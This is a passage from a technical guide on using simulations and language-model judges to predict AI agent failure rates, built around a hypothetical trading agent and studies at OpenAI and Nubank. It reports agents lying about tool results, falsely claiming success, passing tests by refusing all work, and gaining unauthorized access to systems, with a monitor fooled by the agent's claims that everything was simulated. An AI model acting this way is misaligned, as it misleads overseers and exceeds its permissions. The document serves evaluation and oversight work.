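| The failure can recur | The new version can still sell 1,000 shares for a customer who wants $1,000 | The share of simulated failures that the real system would also allow |
| One version is better than another | Version B makes fewer wrong orders than version A | Rank agreement between simulation and production |
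| The rate will rise or fall | Wrong orders will become rarer after the release | The share of predictions with the right direction |
| The rate will be a given number | Three requests in 1,000 will end in a wrong order | The predicted rate and the observed one, as a multiple |

Replaying a failed simulated run in the broker's practice account can confirm that the real system would not block the mistake, but only production records can show that the model makes it with real customers.

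The failure rate in production can rise even when the new version of an agent is better. Suppose version A gets 10 percent of orders wrong when the customer names a sum of money, and version B gets 8 percent wrong. If 2 percent of requests named a sum before the release and 4 percent do afterward, these wrong orders rise from 2 to 3.2 per 1,000 requests. Comparing the versions means testing them on the same requests, but predicting the failure rate also means allowing for changes in what customers ask.

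Kendall's tau is a common measure of rank agreement. It is the number of pairs of versions that the simulation puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

Williams and colleagues measure the error in a forecast rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. A forecast of 2 wrong orders per 1,000 is off by a factor of 3 whether the observed rate is 6 per 1,000 or 2 per 3,000. To avoid dividing by zero, they add 0.5 to the number of failures and 1 to the number of runs, so no wrong orders in 20 runs becomes 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4 percent.

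A score for how well a simulation predicts production results needs a baseline. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing experiments at a large online store. Each experiment had compared two designs, such as two banners, by the share of customers who clicked. The simulation predicted the direction of the difference correctly in 70 percent of the experiments. A rule that always favored the new design would have been right in 57 percent, and the simulation's tendency to predict improvements raised its score. The real results were also so noisy that repeating an experiment would give the same direction only about 69 percent of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70 percent is not clear evidence that the simulation could predict direction.

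### A measure from robotics

Robotics researchers had to compare simulated and real results before developers of language-model agents did, because testing robots by hand is slow. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran the same robot control programs in simulation and on real robots, with about 1,500 attempts in all. They wanted the simulation to rank the programs in the same order as the real tests did, and found that the usual statistics measured this agreement poorly.

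Pearson's correlation measures how well the points fit a straight line, so it is lower when a simulation ranks every program correctly but stretches the differences between them unevenly. Noise can also change it sharply when the programs perform almost equally well. Measures based only on ranks, however, count a swap of two nearly equal programs as heavily as a swap of a good one and a bad one.

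Li and colleagues therefore weight each mistake by its real size. Their measure is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If Rᵢ is the real success rate of version i, and N is the number of versions, then:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulation orders i and j wrongly, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

The formula takes the most serious wrong comparison involving each version and averages their severity over all versions. The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

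Suppose three versions of the trading agent have real success rates of 60, 62 and 90 percent. One simulator reverses the order of the first two, and another reverses the order of the last two. Both have a Kendall's tau of 0.33, because each ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly. But the MMRV is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.013 for the first simulator and (0 + 0.28 + 0.28) ÷ 3 = 0.187 for the second. A team that trusted the second simulator could release a version that fails 28 percentage points more often than the one it rejected.

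If the simulation gives two versions the same score but their real rates differ, the formula counts a violation for the version with the lower real rate and none for the other. Ties are common with only 20 runs per version, so a team should report them separately.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) applies this measure to eight versions of a robot control program, tested in model-generated video, and reports that the simulation ranked them accurately.

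### OpenAI's forecasts of direction

Williams and colleagues tested whether a simulation could predict the direction and size of changes in ChatGPT's behavior. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For each new model, the method was as follows:

1. They drew a random sample of users' messages from conversations with an earlier model, and kept each conversation up to that message.
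2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. GPT-5 Thinking checked the reply for each type of misbehavior, using a fixed prompt. The share of replies that showed a given type was the forecast.
4. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking checked a sample of the new model's real replies with the same prompts.

The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered prohibited or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the team finalized them before looking at the production results, although it had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

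When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. For nine of the content categories, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows how many directions each method predicted correctly over three releases.

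| Change in the production rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 (13 cases) | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| By a smaller factor (14 cases) | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation predicted large changes very well, but small ones little better than chance. Developers can't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so the combined figure of 20 in 27, or 74 percent, is a better guide to how much to trust a prediction.

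The simulation also did better on the 13 large changes than always predicting an increase, which would have been right for eight of them, or 62 percent. But the categories tended to change in the same direction within a release. Four of the five large changes with GPT-5.1 were increases, and three of the four with GPT-5.2 were decreases. The 13 changes are therefore weaker evidence than changes from 13 separate releases would be.

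The poor result for the Challenging Prompts matters to anyone who builds tests from failures. In three of the set's six misses, neither the old model nor the new one produced extremist content on the test prompts, so the set could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. In production, the rate rose almost 18-fold with GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. In another case, the share of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on the test prompts, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A new model can do worse on the requests its predecessor failed while improving on the much larger number it handled well. Scenario families carry a similar risk, because their mix of requests also differs from production's.

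### OpenAI's forecasts of rates

Predicting the rate itself was harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5. The correlation is high partly because some categories are far more common than others, and much of that difference persists from one model to the next. From the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the observed rates works out at about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for the old rates of GPT-5.2.

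Williams and colleagues planned in advance to compare the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that rates would not change. The simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less, because there the old rate was already nearly right and the simulation added its own errors.

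Four categories show how much the results varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

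The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which no one could have predicted from the old rate. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

The simulation also gave better rate forecasts than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. This result is tentative because Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the production data.

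### Environment errors and sampling errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after GPT-5.4's release by running the model on both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's. The figures below are for a hypothetical version of this comparison with the trading agent.

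| Condition | Wrong orders per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| New version in production | 40 |
| New version in the simulation, with requests from its own production period | 20 |
| New version in the simulation, with requests from the old version's period | 30 |

The first two rows use the same version and the same source of requests, so the factor of 2 between them comes from the environment. The last two rows use the same environment, so the factor of 1.5 between them comes from the requests. The developers' forecast is the 30 in the last row, which is off by a factor of only 1.33 because the two errors partly cancel. If the developers obtained more recent requests without improving the environment, the forecast would get worse.

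In OpenAI's data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that the software they used to generate the simulated replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Tools that depend on outside state are a more lasting problem. Calculator hacking involves the browser tool, so a small difference in how the simulation offered or ran that tool could plausibly have suppressed the behavior.

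Developers can measure the environment error before a release by rerunning the current version in the simulation on its own production requests and comparing its simulated and production failure rates. OpenAI tried this with its coding agent, using the tool simulator described earlier. When GPT-5.4 redid its own turns, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in production.

The same comparison can also correct a forecast. Hut and Masoero ran their simulated customers on a period before each experiment, when the real behavior was already known, and fitted a correction to the difference between simulated and real behavior. On 16 of the experiments, this reduced the squared error in the predicted effect sizes by a factor of about 77. If the old trading agent makes 4 wrong orders per 1,000 requests in production but only 2 in the simulation, the developers could double the new version's simulated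 rate to forecast its production rate. The correction assumes that the simulation distorts both versions' results equally, which may be false if the new version uses a tool that the old one did not.

Even a perfect simulation would have to predict production behavior that changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models, though updates to the models' instructions may account for some of this variation. A forecast should therefore specify the period it covers. Williams and colleagues also suggest that using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

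A simulation of one million randomly sampled conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs only once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehavior is likely and then correcting for the uneven sample, but they have not tested this.

### Forecasts without production data

A company launching its first agent has no production conversations, and outside researchers rarely have access to any. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, the public collection that Zhu and colleagues used for their user profiles. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with much older models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new last reply for 100,000 of them.

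Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent production data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of cases, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Without it, the average error for categories such as lying about tools rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

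These results make public conversations a reasonable starting point for testing a chatbot. The results provide little evidence about agents that act through tools, because WildChat contains ordinary chats. The trading team would find few requests to sell stock there, and none linked to an account and a broker.

### Nubank's simulated customers

OpenAI's main experiment simulated one reply at a time. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated whole conversations with customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank. They used Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI and the rest work for Nubank.

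The bank uses the simulator to decide which changes to test with customers. The team first states what a change should improve and what simulated result would justify a live test. It then runs the current agent and the changed version with the same simulator settings and scores both the same way. If the changed version meets the criterion, it goes into a live A/B test, where some customers are randomly assigned to it. Otherwise, the team revises it.

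Snowglobe mocks the tools. When the agent looks up a delivery, the model that plays the customer also writes the tool's response, using a partial description of the account and some rules for keeping the answers consistent. The simulation uses no database, and it does not test the bank's systems, their delays or the lasting effects of an action.

Alcobaça and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four released versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. They found that the simulated customers talked far more than the real ones.

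| | Production | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words from the customer | 19 | 111 |
| Median number of messages from the customer | 3 | 6 |
| Conversations with at most 50 words from the customer | 89.0% | 22.4% |

A quarter of the simulated conversations stopped only because they reached the limit of eight customer messages. Seven specialists from the bank read 100 unlabeled conversations, 50 real and 50 simulated. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77 percent overall.

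Despite these differences, Alcobaça and colleagues report a "high correlation" between simulated and production scores. Each score in the table is the average failure rate on five criteria, such as whether the agent checked the delivery data, so lower is better.

| Version | Production | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| V2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| V3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| V4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

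The Pearson correlation is 0.74 and Kendall's tau is 0.67, but four versions are too few for either figure to mean much. Four versions can be ordered in 24 ways. One matches the production order exactly and three others get a single pair wrong, so a random order would agree at least this well one time in six. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would appear about 26 percent of the time under the usual statistical assumptions.

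The simulation correctly identified both the best and the worst version, which a random order would do in only 2 of 24 cases. When Alcobaça and colleagues resampled the conversations, V4 came out best in 97 percent of the samples and V2 worst in all of them. This shows they simulated enough conversations per version, but it can't make up for having only four versions.

The one mistake was to swap V1 and V3. Their production scores differ by 4.5 percentage points, so the MMRV is (0.045 + 0 + 0.045 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.0225. This low value would be reassuring if the bank only had to avoid terrible versions. But the simulation showed almost no difference between V1 and V3, and it scored the worse one slightly higher. It also exaggerated the gap between V1 and V2, which was 2.9 points in production and 22.5 in the simulation. These errors matter because many repairs to an agent would probably change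 its score by only a few points.

Alcobaça and colleagues also tested a second simulator, which used two prompted language models with the same background information and mix of scenarios as Snowglobe but without its planning. The text of its conversations was almost as similar to the real ones as Snowglobe's, but it ranked V4 last and had a Kendall's tau of −0.33. This comparison makes Snowglobe's results more encouraging, and it shows that similar text was a poor guide to whether a simulator would rank the versions correctly. The User-Sim Index may be a poor guide for the same reason, since it mostly measures how closely simulated users resemble people.

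A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored both the production and the simulated conversations. In an earlier Nubank paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared this judge with the bank's own analysts on four of the five criteria and found that it agreed with them 73–89 percent of the time. Simulation and production therefore match in the judge's scores, which may differ from what customers experienced.

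The earlier paper comes closer to customers' experience by comparing the judged failure rates of the delivery agent's versions with customer satisfaction in live use. The two versions whose failure rates improved most, by about 20–25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, and a version with almost no improvement had almost no gain. The paper describes a strong correlation but doesn't quantify it. The team also used the scores to exclude unpromising versions, so the comparison leaves out versions that scored badly but might have pleased customers.

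### Why the live gains don't prove the simulator right

Nubank replaced the delivery agent with a broader one, Card Management, which it had developed with the simulator. In simulation, unnecessary transfers to a person fell from 22.4 percent of conversations with the first version to 16.0 percent with the best. In the live A/B test, Card Management raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. It also raised the net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, by 36.7 points.

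These gains can't be credited to the simulator alone. The simulation compared versions of Card Management with each other, but the live test compared Card Management with the old delivery agent, which handled fewer kinds of requests and had different instructions. To measure how much of the simulated improvement held in production, the bank would have had to test the first and last versions of Card Management on customers at the same time.

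The bank also used the simulator to look for a model to replace GPT-5.2 in Card Management. It tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. In the simulation, this model failed 35.2 percent of the time when retrieving the card's status, compared with 2.4 percent for GPT-5.2. The team improved the new model's prompt before the live test. In that test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by another 8.8 points, while satisfaction did not change significantly. The live result is evidence for the model with its improved prompt, and the simulation may have been useful mainly for revealing the weakness.

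Nubank also developed the second agent faster, taking 4.4 days per version for Card Management compared with 21.2 for the delivery agent, a 4.8-fold speedup. The team applied what it had learned from the first agent to the second, so some of the speedup would probably have come without a simulator.

The trials also leave out the rejected candidates, so nobody would know if the simulator had rejected a good version. A bank could check for this by giving a few rejected but harmless versions to a small share of customers. Without such trials, the results show that simulation can be part of a successful process, but not how often the simulator's results are correct.

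### Has anyone tested a scenario family?

OpenAI used random samples of conversations, and Nubank generated broad sets of customers and requests. Neither built a family of tests from a single failure and then checked it against production, and no published study appears to have done so with language-model agents.

The closest study is *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). When an agent fails a task, a language model proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the error. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, the data or the file format. For example, if an agent analyzed a spreadsheet but stopped before saving its report, a sibling could ask it to query a database and save the result in a different format. The error has recurred if the agent again does the calculation but never tries to save the result. A failed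 attempt to save it would count as a different error.

Huang and colleagues treat an error as a general behavior of the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none. An explanation of a single failed run can't distinguish these cases, so running a few siblings can show whether a suspected cause is worth building a family of tests around.

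An error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any of the attempts, usually three. An agent that makes the error half the time would make it at least once in three independent attempts 87.5 percent of the time, so this test can show that a failure can recur but gives little information about how often it does. The original failures came from tasks based on ten benchmarks, and the siblings were also generated, so the results measure transfer between artificial tasks.

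A team with good records could run the missing experiment on past releases. It would choose a past failure, build the family using only information available before a certain date after that failure, and run two later versions that have both served customers. It would then search production for requests that match the cause pattern and compare the failure rates. For the trade, ordinary code could find most requests that name a sum of money and check the size of each order. Each failure would provide only one comparison, so the team would need perhaps a dozen failures to say much about the method.

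### The fidelity each claim needs

To show that a failure can recur, a simulation has to reproduce the conditions in the cause pattern and the checks that the faulty action must pass, but much of the rest can be wrong. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of their simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. The same method later underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. One fairly common behavior doesn't show that simulations would reveal most new failures. Finding no failure in a simulation is also much weaker evidence than finding one.

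A simulation that is too easy or too hard can still compare two versions, as long as it is equally so for both. It has to respond to the new version's calls as accurately as to the old one's, which recorded responses often can't do. The evidence supports using simulations to detect large differences. Nubank's simulator identified the best and worst of four versions but reversed the order of two that were 4.5 points apart, and the simulated services in *C-World* moved GPT-5.2 from seventh place to third.

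Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall also requires a realistic mix of requests. OpenAI started from real conversations, and its predictions were good for large changes and poor for small ones. Nobody has shown comparable results with invented requests.

Forecasting the rate itself requires all of this, plus a grader that makes few mistakes and tools and software that behave almost exactly as they do in production. Even OpenAI's forecasts, made with its own production data, were often off by a factor of 2 or more.

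The 20 trading scenarios could therefore show that a new version still confuses dollars with shares, and perhaps that it does so much less often than the old one. To estimate how often the error would happen in production, the developers would also need to know how many requests name a sum of money. If 1 percent do and the agent gets 5 percent of those wrong, about 5 requests in 10,000 will end in a bad trade. The 1 percent can come from production records, but the 5 percent holds only if the simulated requests are as difficult as the real ones.

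## Scoring a family and deciding on a release

To calculate a failure rate, developers need a rule for deciding whether each run passed. The rule can check the final state of the simulated system, check the agent's actions, or have a language model judge the transcript.

| Pass rule | In the trading example | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The account holds five fewer shares | The agent sold 1,000 shares and bought 995 back |
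| Actions | The order log shows one sale of five shares | The closing message tells the customer that the sale failed |
| Language-model judge | The closing message describes the sale accurately | The order contains a wrong number that looks plausible |

Anthropic recommends using code to grade agents where possible, language models where necessary, and people to check both. It also advises grading the result rather than the sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the designers didn't expect. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but it failed the test as written.

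Some actions matter even if the agent later reverses them. An agent that sells 1,000 shares and buys most of them back has exposed the customer to a large risk, even though the final number of shares is right. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) in which agents had broken the required procedure in 27–78 percent of reported successes. The trading team should therefore check the account for the result the customer wanted and the order log for actions the agent must never take.

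The correct order also changes from one scenario to the next.

| Request | Share price | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| "Sell about $1,000 of Acme" | $190 | 5 shares |
| "I need $1,000, so please sell enough Acme" | $190 | 6 shares, because five raise only $950 |
| "Sell about $2,000 of Acme" | $40 | 50 shares |
| "Take €6,000 out of my Acme holding", with a price lookup that times out once | €12 | 500 shares |
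| "Sell 1,000 shares of Acme" (control) | $190 | 1,000 shares |

Code can do the division, but developers have to decide how to round for each wording. A rule that always rounded to the nearest share would fail an agent that correctly sold six shares for the customer who needs $1,000. Small grading errors like this can distort scores across a whole benchmark. Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where one check marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991. According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95 percent after the company fixed such errors and ran the model in less restrictive agent software.

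### Agents that pass by refusing

A rule that only forbids oversized orders would pass an agent that refuses every sale. Chawla and Koul's cut-point test has the same weakness. It passes any repaired tool that blocks the recorded order, including one that blocks every order.

The table shows how four hypothetical agents would score on the 20 variants and on ten controls. Five controls are requests to sell five shares, and the other five are requests to sell 1,000 shares worth $190,000.

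| Agent | Variants with no oversized order | Variants with the correct order | Controls with the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every sale | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Divides every number by the share price | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Converts correctly but refuses sales above $100,000 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Handles every request correctly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

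Requiring the correct order exposes the agent that refuses everything, but not the two agents in the middle. For some failures, a stricter rule can't replace controls. If an agent deleted a file it should have kept, the right outcome in every variant is to keep the file, so only a control with a file the agent should delete would reveal an agent that never deletes anything.

Developers should report the controls separately, because in a combined score the 20 variants would outweigh them. When Anthropic added web search to its chatbot, it tested both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't. Anthropic needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and tests to get the balance right.

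### How far to trust a language-model judge

Researchers usually compare a judge's verdicts with people's and report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Judges do best when they have a specific question and the evidence to answer it. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the judge and the human annotators agreed on 95.7 percent of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84–0.92 for a judge with a list of the steps each task required. That range is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted every case that people found ambiguous as an agreement.

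Judges are less reliable when they assess how an agent worked over a long run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with three annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges did well on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources, but had trouble deciding from a long log whether it had followed its instructions throughout. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the kappa between judge and human ratings was 0.75 and 0.86 for two measures of the final output but only 0.48 for the soundness of the agent's plan for checking its work. People also agreed less with one another about the plans, so the lower kappa was partly due to the question being harder to judge consistently.

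The choice of judge also affects the scores. *PAUSE* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini agreed with people less often than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, especially on hard tasks. When *iOSWorld* (2026) tried five alternative judges on the same 128 runs, one erred mostly in the opposite direction from the rest. A team that changes its judge between two versions of an agent could mistake a difference between the judges for a change in the agent.

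A judge may overlook the mistake in this trade. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists "argument blindness", a failure to notice that an agent passed the wrong values to a tool, among the errors that judges make with agent transcripts. A judge may treat $1,000 in the request and 1,000 shares in the order as a match. Judges also tend to accept a confident closing message. Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Advani and colleagues (2026) in which no judge scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success by agents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Code should therefore check the number of shares, and the judge should assess only questions such as whether the closing message is clear.

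An agent's reasoning can also mislead a judge. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. In the most serious one, a monitoring model flagged about 1 percent of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50 percent when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results.

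Before relying on a judge, a team can test it the way *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did. Three experts labeled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same instructions and the same record of database changes that the judge had. They gave separate verdicts on the agent and the simulated user. The trading team would need both, because a run in which the simulated customer volunteers the number of shares is weak evidence about the agent. A judge should also be able to decline to answer. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when its judge is uncertain and sends the case to a person if the judge is still uncertain afterward.

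Even an accurate judge can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose an agent really fails 5 percent of its runs, and the judge catches 90 percent of the failures but also flags 5 percent of the good runs. The judge will report a failure rate of

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25 percent

This judge is right about 95 percent of the time, yet it nearly doubles the failure rate, and more than half of the runs it flags are fine. If people label a sample of runs, developers can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

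true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 5 percent

The correction is sensitive to mistakes in the estimates. If the false alarm rate were 8 percent instead of 5, the same reported rate would mean that the agent fails only 1.5 percent of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develop ways to combine a small set of human labels with a large set from a judge. *Noisy but Valid* uses its method to test whether a failure rate exceeds a chosen limit.

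### Repeated runs

An agent that succeeds on a scenario 90 percent of the time has a 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, chance of passing all of five independent runs. Researchers call the chance of passing all k runs pass^k, and the chance of passing at least one pass@k. For this agent, pass@5 is 99.999 percent. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick the best of several attempts, but an agent has only one attempt when a customer asks it to sell stock.

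The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k across a family. If an agent always passes 18 of 20 scenarios and always fails the other two, its average is also 90 percent, but it passes five runs in a row on 90 percent of the scenarios. Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of retail tasks in one run and on 25 percent in all eight runs. If every task had had the same 61 percent chance, the eight-run figure would have been about 2 percent.

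An overall score can also look stable while the results for individual scenarios change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same agent five times on 32 test situations. Its quality index varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed the formal check every time in only 15 situations, failed it every time in one, and had mixed results in the other 16. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates a success rate for each task from repeated runs before averaging across tasks. The trading team should also keep the results for each scenario, because two scenarios that fail every time need a different repair than occasional failures across all of them.

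Small improvements take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

### Related variants carry less information

Variants of one failure tend to pass or fail together, so 200 of them aren't worth 200 unrelated tests. Suppose a team has 10 families of 20 scenarios, and the results within each family have a correlation of 0.3. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent scenarios:

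effective number = 200 ÷ (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3) = 200 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 30

If the agent passes 80 percent of the 200 scenarios, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 30 effective scenarios, the margin is about 14 points.

More variants of the same ten failures would barely help the team learn how the agent handles failures in general. Expanding each family from 20 scenarios to 100 would raise the effective number of scenarios only from 30 to about 33, while spreading the original 200 scenarios over 20 families would raise it to 54. The team still needs many variants of the trade to find out whether the trading mistake is gone.

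In practice, developers don't need to know the correlation in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that estimates the error from the scores themselves:

clustered error = √(ordinary error² + (1 ÷ n²) × S)

n is the number of scenarios. S is the sum, over every ordered pair of different scenarios in the same family, of the product of their scores' differences from the overall average. It is large when the scores in a family tend to be high or low together. Another method, available in *evalci* (2026), repeatedly draws whole families at random and measures how much the average changes. This method also works for repeated runs of one scenario, which are related in the same way. With only ten families, both estimates are rough.

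Ignoring such relationships is one way to underestimate the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical language-model evaluations report errors that are 40–60 percent too small.

A perfect score has a margin of error too. An agent that fails 3 percent of the time would still pass 100 independent runs in a row about 5 percent of the time, so 100 passes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of independent runs. If the effective number of runs is 30, the limit is about 10 percent. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 requests would take about 3,000 independent runs with no failures.

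### Why the old version must run again

Testing a repair only on cases the old agent failed exaggerates the repair's benefit. The exaggeration is larger with production requests than with variants, because most production requests rarely fail.

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 different prompts. It fails 100 of them half the time and the other 9,900 1 percent of the time. Running each prompt once produces about 50 failures from the difficult group and 99 from the easy one, or 149 in all. If the developers save these 149 prompts and run the agent on them again, it will fail about 25 of the difficult prompts and one of the easy ones. The failure rate seems to have fallen from 100 percent to about 17 percent, although nobody has changed the agent.

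A new version that fails 17 percent of the saved prompts is therefore no better than the old one, as the developers would see if they reran both.

Even this comparison can mislead developers about how the new version will perform in production. Suppose it never fails the 100 difficult prompts but fails the other 9,900 twice as often, or 2 percent of the time. On the saved prompts, its failure rate is 1.3 percent, compared with 17 percent for the old version. But on all 10,000 prompts, failures rise from 149 to 198. Williams and colleagues also found that results on Challenging Prompts, which earlier models had failed, sometimes moved in the opposite direction from results in production. Developers should therefore add a random sample of ordinary requests to the saved failures.

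Teams should also measure how much a score moves when nothing has changed. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does this by rerunning an unchanged agent and by making small, matched changes to the prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model. If a team's method often finds a difference between two samples of the old trading agent, it can't be trusted to compare the old agent with the new one.

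### A release procedure

The developers should write down the release criteria before they run the new version. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose whichever measure makes it look good. The hypothetical criteria below assume 20 runs of each scenario with each version, or 800 runs per version.

| Measure | Release the new trading agent only if |
|---|---|
| Severe failures | No order is worth more than ten times what the customer asked for |
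| 20 visible variants | Correct orders rise by at least 20 percentage points |
| 10 held-out variants | Correct orders rise by at least 15 percentage points |
| 10 controls | The margin of error rules out a fall of more than 5 percentage points |

The last criterion is stricter than requiring no significant difference, since a small test might miss a serious decline. The plan should also specify how the team will handle many comparisons. If the team runs independent tests on ten families, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. *evalci* adjusts for this across every comparison, including those the team might prefer not to report.

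A written plan also makes later corrections visible. After registering their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that they had copied one of the old rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had favored their method, and they reported the effect of correcting it.

#### Comparing the versions in pairs

Developers should run both versions on the same scenarios, with the same simulated user, tools and judge. They then calculate the difference in score for each scenario and average the differences. This removes much of the noise caused by some scenarios being harder than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the error of that average as the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of scenarios.

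Suppose each version's success rates on the 20 visible variants have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, but the difference between the two versions on each variant has a standard deviation of only 15. The standard error of the average improvement is 15 ÷ √20, or 3.4 points. If the team treated the two sets of results as coming from unrelated scenarios, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and an improvement of 10 points could easily be noise.

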